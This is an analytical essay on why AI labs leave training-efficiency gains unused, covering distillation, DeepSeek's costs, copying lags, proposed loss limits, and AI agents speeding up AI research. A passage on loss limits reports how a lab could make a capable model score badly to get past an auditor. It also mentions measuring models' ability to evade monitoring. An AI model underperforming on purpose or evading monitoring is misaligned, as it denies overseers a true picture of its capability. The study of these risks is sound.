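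Epoch AI gauges the strength of spillovers using an estimate that a company's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research by 10%. If that relation held for much larger changes, tenfold more research by others would multiply the company's value by 1.6 to 2. Epoch AI acknowledges that market value is not the same as compute efficiency, but the estimate gives no reason to think that spillovers could replace 90% of a lab's compute.

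### What distillation can transfer

Distillation is the most promising of the three because it mainly helps the lab that is behind. In the best-documented case, DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to write about 800,000 worked examples (roughly 4 billion tokens) and trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on them. Epoch AI reports the trained models' scores on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

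| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen distilled from R1 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Same | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Same | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Same | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The model with 7 billion parameters keeps almost all of R1's ability on MATH but loses much of it on the other two tests. Distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. A company could therefore make distillation look far more powerful than it is by choosing its benchmarks carefully.

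Estimates of how much compute distillation saves are smaller when they cover a wider range of abilities. Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with six times fewer training tokens, though distillation was only part of its method. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. These comparisons count tokens or parameters rather than compute, so Epoch AI considers them only weak evidence that distillation can reduce the compute needed by several times.

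Training on another model's outputs is also cheap. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and alleges that MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with the model. At an assumed 10,000 tokens each, those exchanges would total 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for its Qwen models. Even at $15 per million tokens, the 2025 list price for Claude Sonnet's output, they would have cost only $1.5 million.

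But a lab can distill only a model it can use, and it still needs its own reinforcement learning to develop reasoning across many kinds of task. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. It concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, although a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that.

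### DeepSeek's $6 million model

DeepSeek appeared to have done exactly that when it released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1, which it built from V3, on 20 January 2025. Its technical report put V3's training cost at $5.576 million. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by about $590 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company in American history. Investors seemed to conclude that labs would need far fewer chips.

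The $5.576 million figure was accurate, but it covered only V3's final training. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours used by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek stated that this left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries, data and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. If final runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as at OpenAI, Z.ai or MiniMax, between 9.6% and 22.6%, that compute would have cost $25 million to $58 million in total. In the January 2025 essay discussed earlier, Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth roughly $1 billion.

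American models also cost less to train than many people assumed. Amodei said Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic gave a similar figure for its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a note published by Willison (2025). If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million to train, that was about 5.4 times the cost of V3.

Amodei argued that such a saving was on trend. He attributed a three- to fourfold fall in cost to ordinary progress, and allowed another factor of two because he considered V3 that far behind the leading American models. That allowance is doubtful, because V3 scores 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 130 for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 129 for GPT-4o, though the margins of error overlap. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* also treats V3 as a match for GPT-4o.

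Without that allowance, V3 was 1.3 to 1.8 times cheaper than the trend, or 2.2 to 3 times cheaper if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $50 million. Some of the saving may have come from distillation, which would not have helped the labs whose models DeepSeek was matching. The rest, which includes savings from V3's 8-bit arithmetic and finer division into experts, is about the size of gap that Christiano considered normal at the frontier.

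The episode is therefore some evidence that richer labs had left an efficiency gap of up to about 3x, but no evidence of a gap of 10x or more. Even the 3x gap is uncertain, because by December 2024 those labs may have been using similar methods in models they had not yet released. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained months earlier, so comparing it with V3 doesn't separate the difference between the companies from the effect of the later date.

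Nvidia's share price passed its earlier record within six months. Labs kept buying chips, and cheaper training let them do more with each one.

### How long copying takes

R1 is clearer evidence of how quickly a rival can copy an advance than of how much copying costs. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months later. Epoch AI scores R1 at 140, above the preview's 136 but below the full o1's 143. An updated R1 almost matched the full o1 in May 2025, five months after the full o1 appeared.

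R1 may also have taken less compute to train than o1. Epoch AI estimates 4e24 FLOP for R1 and, speculatively, 4e25 for o1, assuming that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and added little compute. Epoch's range for GPT-4o is 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP, so o1 could have taken 2.5 to 12 times as much compute as R1.

Release dates don't show when a lab first got a method working. OpenAI had probably finished much of its work on o1 well before announcing it, and a rival may reproduce a method long before selling a product that uses it. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had its own version of reasoning training working within about two weeks of the o1 announcement, although Anthropic didn't release its first reasoning model until February 2025.

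Getting the full benefit of a method can take much longer than getting it to work. Anthropic's capability scores began rising faster about a year after OpenAI's did, either because large-scale reinforcement learning took longer to produce large gains at Anthropic or because coding agents had begun to help with its research. nostalgebraist favours the first explanation. Each company sped up only once, whereas the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before if reasoning models had doubled its pace in 2024 and coding agents had doubled it again in 2025. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, and it was again after both had, so it caught up.

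Anthropic's statement on Mythos Preview fits this account, because the company said it had interviewed the people involved and found no significant help from AI models. But the statement covers only one model, and outsiders cannot check it. Both explanations could also be true, since coding agents could have helped Anthropic build the many training tasks that large-scale reinforcement learning needs.

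A longer series is available for Chinese companies. The table lists six of their strongest models and, for each, the time since an American model first scored at least as high. The dates and scores come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Release | Score | First American model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 3.5 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
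| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 4.5 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.5 months |

The scores could be off by two or three points in either direction. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so an error of that size would change the estimated lag by about two months.

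In April, Epoch AI quoted the head of Zhipu AI as saying that the gap between Chinese and American AI might be widening. By these scores, the lag was about four and a half months in both April and July. The true lag is longer, because the comparison leaves out models that American labs use only internally.

By a rough calculation, a lab that is four and a half months behind the leader and has a tenth of its training compute must be about 3.6 times as efficient. This assumes that the frontier's training compute grows 5x a year and its efficiency 3x, so the leader has about 2.8 times the lab's effective compute. The result is in line with the several-fold saving that Epoch AI attributes to distillation. But the difference in training compute may be smaller than tenfold. V4-Pro took about 1e25 FLOP, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 1e26. If the leader used only 3x as much compute,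 the Chinese lab would hardly need to be more efficient.

General capabilities have spread within about half a year. The lag for a particular method could be much shorter or longer, because a lab can match a rival's scores without knowing how the rival achieved them.

### When saving money is not the goal

A lab may leave a known saving unused because adopting it would take too long. Suppose a 1.1x gain would save $91 million on a $1 billion run but delay the new model by a month. If the model will bring in $150 million of extra profit each month, adopting the method loses money. A 2x gain, which would save $500 million, would justify a delay of up to three months. Intense competition makes each month more valuable, so labs have more reason to skip small gains, though large ones can still be worth the delay.

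Most labs do not keep their savings as profit either. In the January 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that companies spend all their gains in cost efficiency on training smarter models, because a more intelligent system is worth so much. OpenAI's compute budget has roughly tripled in a year even though training has become more efficient. An outsider who looks only at spending would see no sign of an efficiency gain and might wrongly conclude that the lab had ignored it.

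Rivals can also catch up while a leader is focused on cost rather than capability. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter, and DeepSeek closed the gap during that period. OpenAI's temporary change of focus therefore explains part of how DeepSeek caught up.

Some labs also have aims other than profit. Anthropic's chief executive acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

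### Agreements to hold back

Two proposals from late 2026 would have labs hold back deliberately. In the post that accompanied OpenAI's loss figures, Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Labs would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said agreeing on such limits would be "very wise".

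A limit on loss restricts how good a pretrained model may be, but not how cheaply a lab may train it. A lab with a new 2x method could still reach the permitted loss at half the cost. Labs usually use such gains to train models with a lower loss, which the limit would prevent.

Unused improvements would therefore build up while the limit lasted. Larsen and colleagues warn that somebody could leak or steal them, and that a lab could catch up very quickly if it broke the agreement or the limit was relaxed. Suppose a limit holds for a year in which efficiency improves 3x and available compute grows 5x. The first run afterwards would have 15 times the effective compute of the last one before. With the two exponents used earlier, 0.05 and 0.154, its reducible loss would be 13% or 34% lower. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well, but they still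 support a limit on loss alone because even a temporary delay gives more time.

Labs could also get round the limit by making a very capable model score badly. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on any text containing a Z. An auditor would easily catch this trick but might miss a subtler one.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan warned that companies limited only in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks reinforcement learning may be more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and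 has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Lorica, summarising the reply, points out that labs could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train. A limit on one stage of training would then leave gains unused at that stage and speed up the search for gains elsewhere. Kaplan would also measure a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is accelerating AI research. A limit on overall capability would also cover gains from reinforcement learning.

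Under a plan from Anthropic's Amodei, labs would wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that in late November Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI systems improving themselves. At 3x a year, efficiency improves by about 1.14x in six weeks, so a delay of that length sets a lab back much less than the waits of a year or more caused by engineering problems and slow copying.

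## What changes when AI systems do the engineering

Amodei's plan for a waiting period assumes that AI systems can already speed up AI research, and the leading labs now give them a large share of the work. This makes it possible to test two explanations for why efficiency gains go unused. Cheap AI labour should help labs use more of these gains if the obstacle is a shortage of skilled engineers, but should help much less if labs can't afford enough experiments.

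The earlier $50 million search project roughly illustrates the difference. It spent $30 million on 20 people for a year and $20 million on experiment compute. If AI systems did the people's work for free, the project would cost $20 million. On a $1 billion run, a search for a 2x gain would then break even at a 4% chance of success instead of 10%, and a search for a 1.1x gain at 22% instead of 55%. A search for a 1.02x gain would still lose a little money even if it was certain to succeed.

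But if labour became almost free, a lab would use more of it and try to use less compute. The value of AI engineers depends on how well labour can substitute for compute.

### Labour, compute and research output

Economists often describe such a trade-off with this production function:

Y = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, K is experiment compute, L is labour (from people or AI systems), and a is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ) and measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the price of compute halves relative to that of labour, a lab that minimises its costs will use four times as much compute per worker at an elasticity of 2, but only 1.4 times as much at 0.5.

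Suppose a = 0.5 and labour and compute both start at 1, so output does too. The lab then gets 100 times as much labour but no more compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5 and output rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)^2, or about 30.

| Elasticity | Output with 10x labour | Output with 100x labour | Output with unlimited labour |
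|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.7 | 2.4x | 3.7x | 5x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3x | 30x | No limit |

When the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, the two are complements, and the supply of compute limits how far extra labour can raise output. At an elasticity of 0.5, tripling compute alone raises output 1.5x and using 100 times as much labour alone raises it 2x, but doing both raises it 5.8x. OpenAI's compute budget has roughly tripled in a year, so even with strong complementarity, AI engineers would still be able to raise output substantially.

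The ceiling also depends on the starting point. A commenter on the debate imagined a company with today's compute and a single, slow researcher called Bob. Bob could use the same formula to conclude that billions of much faster colleagues would hardly help, which is absurd because he alone would leave almost all of the company's compute unused. A company as short of labour as Bob's has a low value of a in the formula. At an elasticity of 0.5 the ceiling is 1/a, so lowering a from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the ceiling from 2x to 10x.

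Duplicated work lowers all these figures. Tadepalli raises research output to a power λ, which is below 1 when parallel researchers repeat each other's work. If λ were 0.5, the 30x in the table would speed up progress only 5.5x. Duplication may be worse among AI systems than among people, since a thousand copies of one model are likely to have many of the same ideas.

### What labs' past spending suggests

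*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) contains the only direct estimates of the elasticity for frontier labs. Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, compute and the rental price of chips. They measured how much the ratio of research compute to staff rose as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

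This gave an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). At that value, 100 times as much labour would multiply research output by about 35 in the example above. Changing one assumption lowered the estimate to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour would not raise research output without extra compute.

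The assumption concerns what researchers need compute for. In the first version they need FLOP, and any FLOP will do. In the second they need experiments close to the size of a frontier run, and the number they can afford is

E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

Here x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as good as a full-sized one, x is 1,000.

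The same spending pattern can support opposite conclusions about whether compute is a good substitute for labour. Suppose the price of a FLOP falls tenfold while wages stay the same and frontier runs grow a hundredfold, so that a frontier-sized experiment costs ten times as much. Over the same period, labs spend a growing share of their money on compute. If they need FLOP, they have moved heavily towards the input that became cheaper, so it must be a good substitute for labour. If they need frontier-sized experiments, they are spending more on the input that became more expensive, which suggests they can't do without it.

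We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most labs' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much outside its final runs as on them. The exact ratio doesn't affect the estimates if it stays constant, but a change over time could distort both. Assuming a constant ratio also means that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in the data, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

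They repeated the analysis with different years, with DeepMind alone, and with other ways of calculating prices. The second version always gave an elasticity close to zero or below it. The first was less stable, giving 1.49 for the years from 2020 and 0.89 with a different measure of compute prices. The latter is just below 1, which makes labour and compute weak complements, and at that value 100 times as much labour would raise output only about 7x. Data from four companies, with 27 observations in total, can rule out few views, but a lab whose experiments must be close to full size has less use for cheap labour.

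### Can labs work around a shortage of compute?

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson responds to an argument from Epoch AI. Epoch pointed out that inputs are often complements elsewhere in the economy. One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. That value would limit the increase in research output to 5x in the example above.

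Davidson replied that researchers with plenty of time and skill can find ways around a shortage of compute. They can think longer about which experiment to run, stop a failing one early, and learn more from each result. They can also work on improvements that take little compute to test, such as better tools for a finished model. Factories in the manufacturing data had much less freedom to reorganise their work like this. In the second version above, better researchers would raise x. If AI systems could learn as much from an experiment as people learn from one ten times larger, the lab would in effect have ten times as much experiment compute.

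The main objection is that some experiments have to be large, because small tests can miss improvements that depend on scale. Reasoning alone would not reveal the size of a gain that appears only near full scale.

Davidson's answer is that frontier runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it once could. If progress depended on them, it should have slowed over the past ten years, and it hasn't. A commenter replied that individual labs may have kept up by spending more. A lab that runs 500 tests at 0.1% of the size of its final run spends half as much on tests as on the final run, whether that run costs $1 million or $100 million. Davidson thought that final runs had still taken up a growing share of labs' compute since 2015, but wasn't confident.

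Denain and Wu's estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending supports the commenter on one point. The compute OpenAI used outside its final runs could in principle have been enough for some near-frontier tests, although the company also needed it for other work.

How much the dispute matters depends on the type of gain. Some proven improvements go unused because nobody has time to add them to the training software. Adding them takes labour and a little compute for debugging, so AI systems that do engineering should be able to add them quickly even if the elasticity for discovering new methods is close to zero.

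### AI agents in a public training contest

The best public record of who finds efficiency gains is the nanoGPT speedrun, the contest in which Keller Jordan introduced Muon. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as they can. In April 2026 METR published a study of all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup.

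The study used an AI coding tool to help classify each record by where its main idea came from and how hard that idea was to see.

| Origin of the idea | Share of the speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7x |
| Adapted from existing work with significant changes | 3.0x |
| Invented during the contest | 1.6x |

Most of the speedup came from already published methods. Contestants used up many of these early. Only one of the first 20 records used a newly invented method, Muon, compared with a third of the later records. Ideas that the study rated shallow or moderate produced about 21x of the 31x speedup. One record gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released software library.

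Four records, all from late 2025 or early 2026, credited an AI agent alongside a human. The agents improved the code that shares work between chips, combined several steps of the loss calculation into one, changed how the program reads memory, and adjusted the learning rate and the length of the training texts. The study rated none of the four as deep, but they looked much like recent human entries. Four cases are too few for a comparison, and nobody disclosed how much compute the agents used or how often they failed.

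One of these agents also discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for months, which every human contestant had missed. Anybody could have had this gain, because finding it took only patience.

METR later ran its own agents on the contest, starting from the record set in March 2026. It estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour. It then measured how much an agent could spend before a person with the same budget would do better. After six runs, this limit ranged from zero to about $3,000, depending on the model. The best agents therefore beat people up to an improvement of just over 1%, and then fell behind.

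The apparent gains from the older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, though METR thought the contest would accept only about 70% of their changes. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of these runs, even though a single training run takes less than two minutes. This fits the view that compute soon becomes the main expense once labour is cheap. But METR's setup was wasteful because it gave each agent constant access to 32 chips, which left the agents little reason to choose their experiments carefully.

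### AlphaEvolve's 1%

AlphaEvolve, an agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is an early example from a frontier lab. It uses language models to write variations of a program, tests them automatically, and builds on the best ones. It sped up an important matrix multiplication routine in Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so the routine must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time. Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve had improved how work is scheduled in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

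On a $1 billion run, a 1% saving is worth about $10 million, enough for six or seven engineers for a year at the salaries assumed earlier. People could probably have found the faster routine, since Google said AlphaEvolve reduced this kind of work from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. But Google's engineers had other work to do in those weeks. AlphaEvolve could search quickly because timing a small piece of code costs little, whereas testing a new training method may take a run that costs millions of dollars.

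### More code and more experiments

By 2026 AI agents were part of ordinary work at OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (2026), which the company published in September, describes how its own researchers used them. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI output a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. In total, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June.

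The kind of work agents did also changed. In January they mainly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of every kind of work, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. Some teams that used to hold regular sessions to help colleagues fix broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output. The agents also needed a lot of supervision. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

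These changes affect the kind of work that delayed GPT-4.5, whose staff spent months preparing and debugging software. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) suggests that agents help with some parts of this work more than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Agents may therefore reduce routine work much faster than they reduce the need for the few engineers who understand the whole system.

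The number of experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. It is hard to tell how much AI contributed to this, because OpenAI's compute had also grown a great deal, and a researcher with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments without any help from AI. OpenAI expects the tasks that AI does worst to take up more of researchers' time, and says compute may become a more important limit as other obstacles disappear.

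An incident in August offers a little evidence that compute already limits research at OpenAI. After the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, the number of chips running reinforcement learning on this class of model fell by another 59% in a week. Researchers made up for about 85% of the fall by putting other models on the freed chips, so OpenAI evidently had enough labour to keep most of them in use. However, the replacement work may have been much less valuable than the Astra experiments.

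Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. If we suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, this multiplies a researcher's output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Research also needs compute, so if its total output grows with labour to the power of 0.55, the overall speedup is about 1.8x.

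That calculation treats every line of code as equally useful. AI systems often use more lines to do the same job, and researchers ask for tools and charts that they would never have written by hand. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and half of it has almost no value, the increase in useful code is 2.7x instead of 8x. A researcher's output then rises 1.6x, and research as a whole rises 1.3x.

A lab can do more research without becoming more efficient at training. Extra experiments may only confirm that ideas don't work, and the lab can use better software to make its products more reliable. The most relevant measure would be the compute a lab needs to reach a fixed level of performance, compared month by month. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes this measure.

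### How much faster is one lab?

The most detailed attempt to measure the overall effect is METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It used an Anthropic index that combines many tests into one score. The score had been rising by about 15 points a year, and from October 2025 it rose by about 29. METR estimated the acceleration at 1.9x, with a 95% interval from 1.5x to 2.8x.

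METR judged that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. On that basis, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7x as fast as its historical rate, which is roughly what METR's numbers imply (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). The result surprised the forecasters, who belong to the AI Futures Project. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%.

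Capability improves through compute as well as efficiency, so efficiency progress must have sped up by more than 1.7x. Suppose the frontier's training compute grows 5x a year and its efficiency 3x, so effective compute grows 15x. If progress in effective compute becomes 1.7 times as fast, effective compute grows about 100x a year (15^1.7). If training compute still grows 5x, efficiency has to improve about 20x a year.

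Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons similarly. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra estimates that for AI to double the pace of overall progress, methods must improve two to three times as fast. At an elasticity of 1, with equal weights on labour and compute, this would take four to nine times as much labour. The figure may now be nearer ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Here, ten times as much labour means each researcher working ten times as fast, which is worth more than hiring ten times as many people.

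The production function gives the labour needed at other elasticities, with a = 0.5 and no extra compute:

| Elasticity | Labour needed for 2x research output | For 2.5x | For 3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| 0.7 | 5.4x | 12x | 26x |
| 1 | 4x | 6.3x | 9x |
| 2 | 3.3x | 4.7x | 6.1x |

If the estimates for Anthropic are right, labour and compute can't be as strongly complementary as Whitfill and Wu's second version implies, unless labour was much scarcer than a = 0.5 assumes. In either case, cheap labour has led to a lot of progress, which is the strongest evidence so far that a shortage of skilled work was holding gains back.

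Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which matches Cotra's figure. Such reports deserve little weight. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. In METR's 2025 trial, AI tools slowed open-source developers down by about 20%, but the developers believed they had been about 20% faster.

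### Reasons to doubt the estimate

The assessment is very uncertain. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, the acceleration ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x. If 80% of the acceleration came from AI, the speedup due to AI would be between 1.1x and 2.5x. The 80% is also a guess, and METR thinks other causes probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. One possible cause, proposed by nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic was then getting the full benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning.

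Most of the tests in the index have clear goals and easily checked answers. AI systems are good at improving performance on such tests, so the index may rise faster than general ability. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the scores of Anthropic's released models, taken alone, could reflect a single jump with Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Only the scores of unreleased models make a sustained acceleration clear. Mowshowitz still finds the larger estimate convincing, and notes that Anthropic had recently put the speedup at 1.5x or more.

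Outsiders can't check the evidence that would help most. METR reports that much of the material Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public can't tell whether METR found that experiment compute was plentiful or only that it hadn't run short yet.

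### Had the gains been within reach?

If AI engineers quickly produce large gains using methods that people had already published or tested, those gains were already within reach, and competition had failed to close the gap because too few people could do the work. The nanoGPT speedrun seems to fit this pattern, since contestants got their largest improvement from imported ideas. The setting that the program ignored for months is an even simpler example.

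A method could be well known and still out of reach for a company that managed its staff sensibly, because a lab could not always have hired the labour it lacked. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much however many people it hired. New staff take time to learn the training software, and a large team has to coordinate its changes.

If the gains instead come from ideas that no human researcher had thought of, finding them required AI, so they would not show that labs had searched badly. OpenAI's matrix multiplication result is an example, though it saves nothing in practice. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for more than fifty years without finding the method.

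The size and length of an acceleration can help distinguish these cases. In the earlier example, a lab that left out 12 small proven improvements a year had a backlog worth about 2x after three years. If efficiency had been improving 3x a year and rose to 20x a year, the extra improvement would use up that backlog in four to five months. The acceleration would then fade unless the agents also found new methods, or large gains that people had misjudged. Anthropic's scores rose at the faster rate for about a year, which is too long for a small backlog alone to explain, though AI probably contributed much less at the beginning.

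A list of the methods Anthropic adopted that year, with the date each was first proposed, would give a much better answer. METR's study of the speedrun did this for all 77 records, but Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep such a list secret.

AI systems may also leave some efficiency gaps open. If every lab relies on a few similar models, the labs will tend to try the same ideas and overlook the same ones. As in the earlier case of five labs that all think alike, the fact that no lab uses a method would then be weaker evidence that the method is bad, even if each lab ran a hundred times as many searches.
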